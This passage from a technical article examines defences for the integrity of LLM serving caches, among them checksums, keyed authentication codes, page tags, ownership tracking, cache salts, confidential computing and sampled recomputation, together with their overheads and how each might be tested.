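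The test also used a light load. The engine handled one request at a time, the shared prefix had only six blocks, and the test machine's CPU and GPU share one memory. On most servers the data has to cross the PCIe connection between them. The travel assistant's prefix has 125 blocks of 2.25 MiB, or about 295 MB. At 25 GB/s, copying it takes

$$\frac{295 \text{ MB}}{25 \text{ GB/s}} \approx 12 \text{ ms}$$

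That speed is realistic. *Building py-kvcache* (2026) reports 24 to 26 GB/s for cache transfers between GPU and CPU, and *SAGA* (2026) uses 25 GB/s as the practical rate for servers with A100 GPUs. If the engine repeats the copy for every hit, 85 requests a second would use the connection's full bandwidth.

Hashing could take much longer than copying. If one CPU core runs SHA-256 at 1 GB/s, it needs about 295 ms for this prefix. Recomputing the 2,000 tokens takes roughly $3.2 \times 10^{13}$ operations (two per parameter and token), or 320 ms on a GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second. The check would then delay an answer almost as much as having no prefix cache. Yamamoto and Matsuura suggest faster hash functions such as BLAKE3 or xxHash3, and hashing on the GPU would avoid the copy. An engine could also check a block once for all requests that start in the same scheduling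 cycle.

### The gap between check and use

A bit flip can occur after the engine has checked a block and before attention reads it. Yamamoto and Matsuura describe this gap as one scheduling cycle, but it is longer for a long answer. The engine looks up a prefix once, when it admits the request, while the model rereads those blocks at every decode step. At 13.8 tokens per second, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 72 seconds, and a flip in the fifth second can affect nearly all of it. The check raises an alarm when the next request uses the same prefix. This protects later requests but doesn't repair answers already under way. To correct those answers, an engine could record which requests are reading each block and restart them after an alarm.

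vLLM registers a new block for reuse before the GPU has finished writing it, but the engine can compute the block's checksum only after the write finishes. A request that hits the block before then gets unchecked data. If a bit flips before the checksum is computed, the checksum will match the corrupted data and later checks will miss the error. The checksum also never protects blocks that only one request uses, because the engine verifies it only on a cache hit.

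### Why a shared store needs a keyed code

Anyone can compute the SHA-256 hash of any data, so an adversary with write access to a cache store can replace a block and save the matching hash beside it. Matching the hash is much harder for a Rowhammer attacker, because changing one number in a block changes about half of the hash's 256 bits, and the attacker would have to flip exactly those bits as well.

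A message authentication code (MAC) prevents this. It is a checksum that depends on a secret key $K$, so only someone with the key can produce a valid one. For block $j$ it could be

$$\tau_j = \text{MAC}_K(h_j,\ \text{id}(D),\ \text{data}_j)$$

Here $h_j$ is the chained hash of the text up to the end of the block, and $\text{id}(D)$ is a hash of the declared computation, including the weights and the number format. The engine that reads the block computes both from its own request and never takes them from the store. If the code covered only the data, an adversary could swap two valid blocks together with their codes, and both would pass. Including $h_j$ and $\text{id}(D)$ makes the check reject swapped blocks and blocks from an outdated adapter, so the code protects lookup as well as content.

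An adversary can still put back an older copy of a block. In a prefix cache this does no harm if the copy was computed correctly, since the same text and declaration give the same state, apart from rounding. But if a faulty worker computed the copy, its authentication code remains valid even after the operator deletes the block, so the operator has to change the key after such a fault.

There seems to be no published test of a keyed code on a KV cache, but measurements from related work suggest how long computing one might take. AES-GCM is a common method that encrypts data and adds an authentication code in one operation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that a single CPU core can run it at up to 13.9 GB/s. At that speed the travel assistant's prefix takes 21 ms, far less than SHA-256 takes at the assumed 1 GB/s.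 On GPUs, authentication can take longer than encryption. *A High-Throughput AES-GCM Implementation on GPUs* (2026), which deals with astronomical catalogues, reports that AES-GCM took 1.72 to 4.89 times as long as encryption without authentication.

A keyed code is only as trustworthy as the machines that hold the key. A compromised engine can sign any data, and an uncompromised engine with a memory fault will sign wrong data without detecting the error.

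### Checking block-table entries

vLLM and Sonar adopted assignment validation as their remedy after BlockJack. The engine keeps a second record, in main memory, of the blocks that the scheduler assigned to each request. Before it uses a block-table entry to read or write, it compares the entry with this record and rejects any mismatch. Wang and colleagues reviewed both patches and found that each rejected the corrupted entries they tried, while requests with correct entries finished normally.

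They note that the check adds work to every inference step, but they give no figure. The comparison itself involves little data. An entry takes 4 bytes and the block it points to takes 2.25 MiB, so checking the travel assistant's prefix means comparing 500 bytes, whereas a checksum would have to read 295 MB. Most of the added time probably comes from reading a table in GPU memory, because the CPU may have to wait for the GPU to finish its current work. *Here is a GIFT* supports this. It describes GIFT, a system that tracks whose data is where, and reports that throughput rose by 50% when GIFT kept its own copy of such tables instead of fetching them from the GPU. A defender against bit flips can't do the same, because checking a copy wouldn't reveal a flip in the table that the GPU reads.

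The check can't detect a mistake by the scheduler. If the scheduler assigns the wrong block, the record and the table are both wrong but still match.

### Page tags

In August 2026, Cloudflare described a protection for blocks that are reallocated from one request to another. Each block (Cloudflare calls it a page) has a tag that changes whenever the engine reallocates it, so the tag is a generation number in the sense of the lifetime condition. The server also records which blocks each request should use and which tags those blocks should have. Suppose the record for request A lists block 12 with tag 7. When A ends, the engine gives block 12 to request B and changes the tag to 8. If another request later tries to use block 12 with tag 7 because of an outdated record, the tags differ and the engine aborts that request.

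Cloudflare measured the cost with two prefill and two decode instances, prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,000:

| Simultaneous requests | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of throughput | 0.53% | 0.38% | 0.79% | 0.43% |
| Increase in 95th-percentile latency | 0.42% | 0.54% | 0.63% | 0.80% |

These are good results for a check that runs throughout an answer. But eight requests are a light load for a company that reports hundreds of requests sharing one cache. With 16 tokens per block, eight requests of this size occupy about 4,600 blocks, and 64 occupy about 36,800. The measurements don't show whether the overhead stays below 1% with that many blocks to check.

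The engine runs the check as a separate step before attention because, according to Cloudflare, building it into the attention program would have created a race between groups of GPU threads. This leaves a small gap between check and use. The check also covers only certain decode operations, and Cloudflare enables it separately for each deployment.

Tags alone would probably not have stopped the GLM-5.3 exposure that Cloudflare reported in October. The engine had properly reserved the blocks involved for the overlong request, so their tags would have matched even though the blocks had not been filled. A late write from an ended request would also pass a tag check, because it changes the data but not the tag. To catch such writes, the receiving machine has to compare the sender's tag with the block's current one and reject the write if they differ.

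### Tracking who owns the data

GIFT goes further and treats the serving engine itself as untrusted, because checks inside a compromised engine would be useless. Its developers demonstrated such a compromise using a flaw in older versions of vLLM that let an attacker run code in the engine. They replaced the function that returns a request's blocks so that every request read the first request's blocks. When two users then introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, the model greeted both as Alice.

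In GIFT, a small separate program called the monitor controls the GPU, and the engine has to send it a request to start each operation. The monitor uses an earlier analysis of which data each kind of operation reads and writes. It records an owner for each KV block, and when an operation writes to a block, the owner of the input becomes the block's owner. If an operation would combine two users' data or read memory without a recorded owner, the monitor does not start it. The monitor also makes an operation wait while another is still writing to the same memory, which prevents GPU operations from changing data between the check and its use.

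This design should have stopped the GLM-5.3 exposure because it assigns ownership based on what an operation wrote. The unfilled blocks would still have belonged to the customers whose data they held, whatever the engine had reserved them for.

GIFT lowered vLLM's throughput by at most 4.1% in tests with several models and workloads. It needed a little over one extra CPU core and less than 130 MB of memory. Developers have to write and check a rule for each kind of GPU operation, partly by hand. The GIFT team has done this for 29 kinds.

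GIFT's developers don't aim to ensure that answers are correct, because they assume users will notice badly degraded output. The experiments on silent divergence contradict that assumption. GIFT would miss a flipped bit, a wrong adapter or a mix-up between two requests from the same user. Its rule that private data has a single owner also fits badly with sharing prefixes between users. The developers don't list prefix caching among the features switched on in their tests, so the 4.1% may not include the overhead of giving it up.

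### What separation costs

A cache salt limits the damage from a wrong lookup to the tenants who use the same salt, but it doesn't check anything. It also makes each group of tenants compute and store its own copy of shared text. Yamamoto and Matsuura mention this loss of sharing but don't measure it. The following estimate for the travel assistant assumes 600 requests an hour, spread evenly over the groups and arriving at random, and an engine that evicts a prefix after five minutes without use.

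| One salt for | Copies of the prefix | Memory if all stay cached | Requests that recompute the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole company | 1 | 0.27 GiB | Almost none |
| Each of 10 departments | 10 | 2.7 GiB | 0.7% |
| Each of 500 employees | 500 | 137 GiB | 90% |

The last column is the probability that a group sends nothing for five minutes. An employee sends 1.2 requests an hour, or 0.1 in five minutes, so the probability for one employee is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.90. Salts for each department would therefore barely reduce cache reuse here, while personal salts would make prefix caching almost useless. The salt also has to be part of the key in every store behind the engine, or the groups will still share entries there.

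A dedicated instance separates tenants more thoroughly because it has its own pool of blocks. Wang and colleagues identify lost batching and lost cache reuse as the drawbacks. In Cloudflare's speed tests of Kimi K2.6, throughput rose from 137 tokens per second with one request at a time to 1,558 with 32 at once, so a tenant who seldom has more than one request running would leave most of that capacity unused. Each instance also needs its own copy of the weights, which is about 16 GB for Qwen3-8B.

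Another option is to recompute shared blocks after a fixed time. With 600 requests an hour and a limit of ten minutes, a damaged block can reach at most about 100 requests. The engine recomputes 2,000 tokens six times an hour, for a total of 12,000. If each question has 200 tokens, prefill already processes 120,000 tokens an hour, so this adds 10%. A limit of one minute reduces the maximum to about ten requests but doubles the prefill work compared with having no limit. Time limits are easy to explain and need no hashing, but an attacker who planted an entry through ordinary requests can plant it again after each expiry.

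### What the hardware protects

Error-correcting memory is the simplest defence against accidental bit flips, and an operator who rents GPUs should check that it is on. The GPU also counts the errors it corrects, which gives an early warning. Wang and colleagues point out that recent Rowhammer studies recommend watching these counts, because an attack usually causes many correctable errors before causing one that escapes correction.

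Confidential computing runs software inside a hardware-protected area that the host's operating system and hypervisor can't read or alter. Recent NVIDIA server GPUs also support this protection. The hardware can also sign a statement of which software it loaded, which a customer can check before sending any data.

How much confidential computing protects the cache depends on where the data is. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) explains that data moving between the CPU and GPU passes through memory outside the protected area. NVIDIA's system uses AES-GCM there, so the receiving side detects any change. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that GPU memory itself holds plain data behind access controls, because encrypting every access would be too slow. Asad and Grunseid write that data in GPU memory is encrypted too, but their list of encrypted channels includes only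 PCIe copies, commands to the GPU and links between GPUs. They also say that they measured speed and took the security as given. The *CloakLM* account is therefore more convincing, and an operator shouldn't expect confidential computing to detect a flipped bit in a cached block in GPU memory.

The same caution applies to CPU memory. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), Intel's early protected areas encrypted memory and verified it with a tree of checksums, whereas newer server designs encrypt it with AES-XTS, which has no authentication code. If someone alters the encrypted data, the affected 16 bytes decrypt to random-looking values without an error, which makes eight numbers wrong in a BF16 cache. Asad and Grunseid say Intel's current system does detect tampering, so operators should ask their provider which protection is active.

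### Encryption without authentication

Many services move the cache out of the protected area. Luo and colleagues explain that the cache can reach gigabytes, so operators put it in ordinary memory or shared storage, usually without encrypting it, to avoid delays. They propose KV-Cloak, which disguises each block with secret matrices and a fresh random reordering. In most cases it reduces speed by less than 1%, and it doesn't noticeably affect the model's accuracy.

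KV-Cloak is a defence against reading and doesn't detect changes. In simplified form, let the store hold $K' = AKB$, where $K$ is the block and $A$ and $B$ are secret invertible matrices. If someone adds $E$ to the stored data, the engine recovers

$$A^{-1}(K' + E)B^{-1} = K + A^{-1}EB^{-1}$$

The engine receives a damaged block without warning. The adversary can't easily choose the resulting error, but random damage is enough to spoil an answer. An operator who uses such a scheme in a shared store still needs a keyed code.

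Full encryption may reduce throughput less than its reputation suggests. When GIFT encrypted the cache blocks that it moved out of the GPU, throughput fell by 11%, which is high but not prohibitive for a sensitive service. Keeping the blocks unencrypted in the monitor's protected memory reduced the loss to 1.9%.

How much confidential computing slows serving depends heavily on the setup. Noor and colleagues warn of substantial performance losses at large batch sizes and describe PipeLLM, a system that predicts the next transfers and encrypts them in advance. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, measured losses of about 1 to 3% on NVIDIA's B200 after tuning, and 30 to 40% with unmodified software. They traced much of the difference to the encrypted channel through which the CPU sends commands to the GPU, where each command takes about 12 microseconds longer. Confidential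 computing raised the time for a synthetic decode step with about 181 commands from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds, but only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds when they recorded the whole step as one command.

Copies between CPU and GPU also slow down, to about 10 GB/s. At that speed, just copying the travel assistant's prefix to the CPU for checking would take about 30 ms. Asad and Grunseid didn't test transfers between separate prefill and decode machines, which account for most of the cache a large service moves.

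None of this protects against the engine's own mistakes, because a bug can make the engine read the wrong block just as easily inside the protected area.

### Recomputing some of the answers

Comparing an answer with a clean recomputation is the only method in the table that tests all four conditions together. A second worker with empty caches can process the prompt and the finished answer in a single prefill. This gives the probability of each token that the first engine chose. If the service always picks the most probable token, every chosen token should rank at or very near the top.

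Suppose the operator recomputes a random 1% of requests, and a fault clearly changes half of the answers it reaches. The chance of catching it within $n$ affected requests is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01 \times 0.5)^n$$

which reaches 95% after about 600 requests. This is slow compared with a checksum, but it can reveal a wrong adapter or a scheduling bug that a checksum would accept. Like GRIEF's replays, it is a poor test for single bit flips. The second worker must not read from the same cache store, and it needs enough cache for the longest prompts, or it may repeat the original fault.

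To speed up decoding, *VeriCache* (Yao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) drafts several tokens with a compressed cache and then checks them against the full cache, so the output is the same as with the full cache alone. It reached up to four times the throughput of ordinary decoding. If the full cache is damaged, however, the system will confirm the wrong tokens, because it uses that cache as its reference. An integrity check therefore has to compute its reference from the request's own text.

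### Testing a defence

A test of a defence must also show that the same fault does harm without the defence. Yamamoto and Matsuura's test of their checksum meets this requirement, since the same four kinds of flip changed between 28% and 90% of answers in their undefended experiment. Hossain and colleagues' tests of cache resets and smoothing do not meet it, because the attack had no effect without those defences.

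The tester should then act as an adversary who knows how the check works. All 120 flips in the checksum test landed before the engine reused the block, so that test couldn't expose the gap after the check. Each defence needs a trial aimed at its own weak point:

| Defence | Trial on an isolated test engine | What a sound defence does |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum at each cache hit | Flip a bit halfway through a long answer | Restarts the answers that read the block |
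| Checksum in a shared store | Replace a test block and its checksum together | Rejects the block, which requires a key |
| Keyed code | Exchange two stored blocks along with their codes | Rejects both |
| Assignment validation | Change an entry after the comparison | Stops before attention reads it |
| Page tags | Let an old transfer finish after the block has a new owner | Refuses the late data |
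| Recomputing a sample | Damage a store that both workers can reach | Still finds the difference |

Some defences will fail their tests, and the operator should record that limit in the threat model. The tester also has to check what happens after an alarm. Recomputing a prefix or aborting a request takes time, so an adversary who can cause faults repeatedly could use the alarms to slow the service down. With a log of alarms for each block and machine, the operator could at least see that this is happening.

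Overhead measurements should use the service's real traffic, with its usual prompt lengths, share of cache hits and peak number of simultaneous requests. They should report the slowest answers as well as the average, since a check that waits for the GPU may cause long delays for only a few requests. The runs with and without the defence must be otherwise identical. Asad and Grunseid ran each comparison on the same machine and disks and restarted the machine between runs. An early test without these precautions had shown a 16% performance loss for a workload whose true loss was 2%.

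False alarms also add to a check's overhead. If a test of 3,000 requests produces none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean 100 false alarms a day on a service that handles 100,000 requests a day. A false alarm from a checksum causes an unnecessary recomputation, but one from page tags aborts a customer's request.
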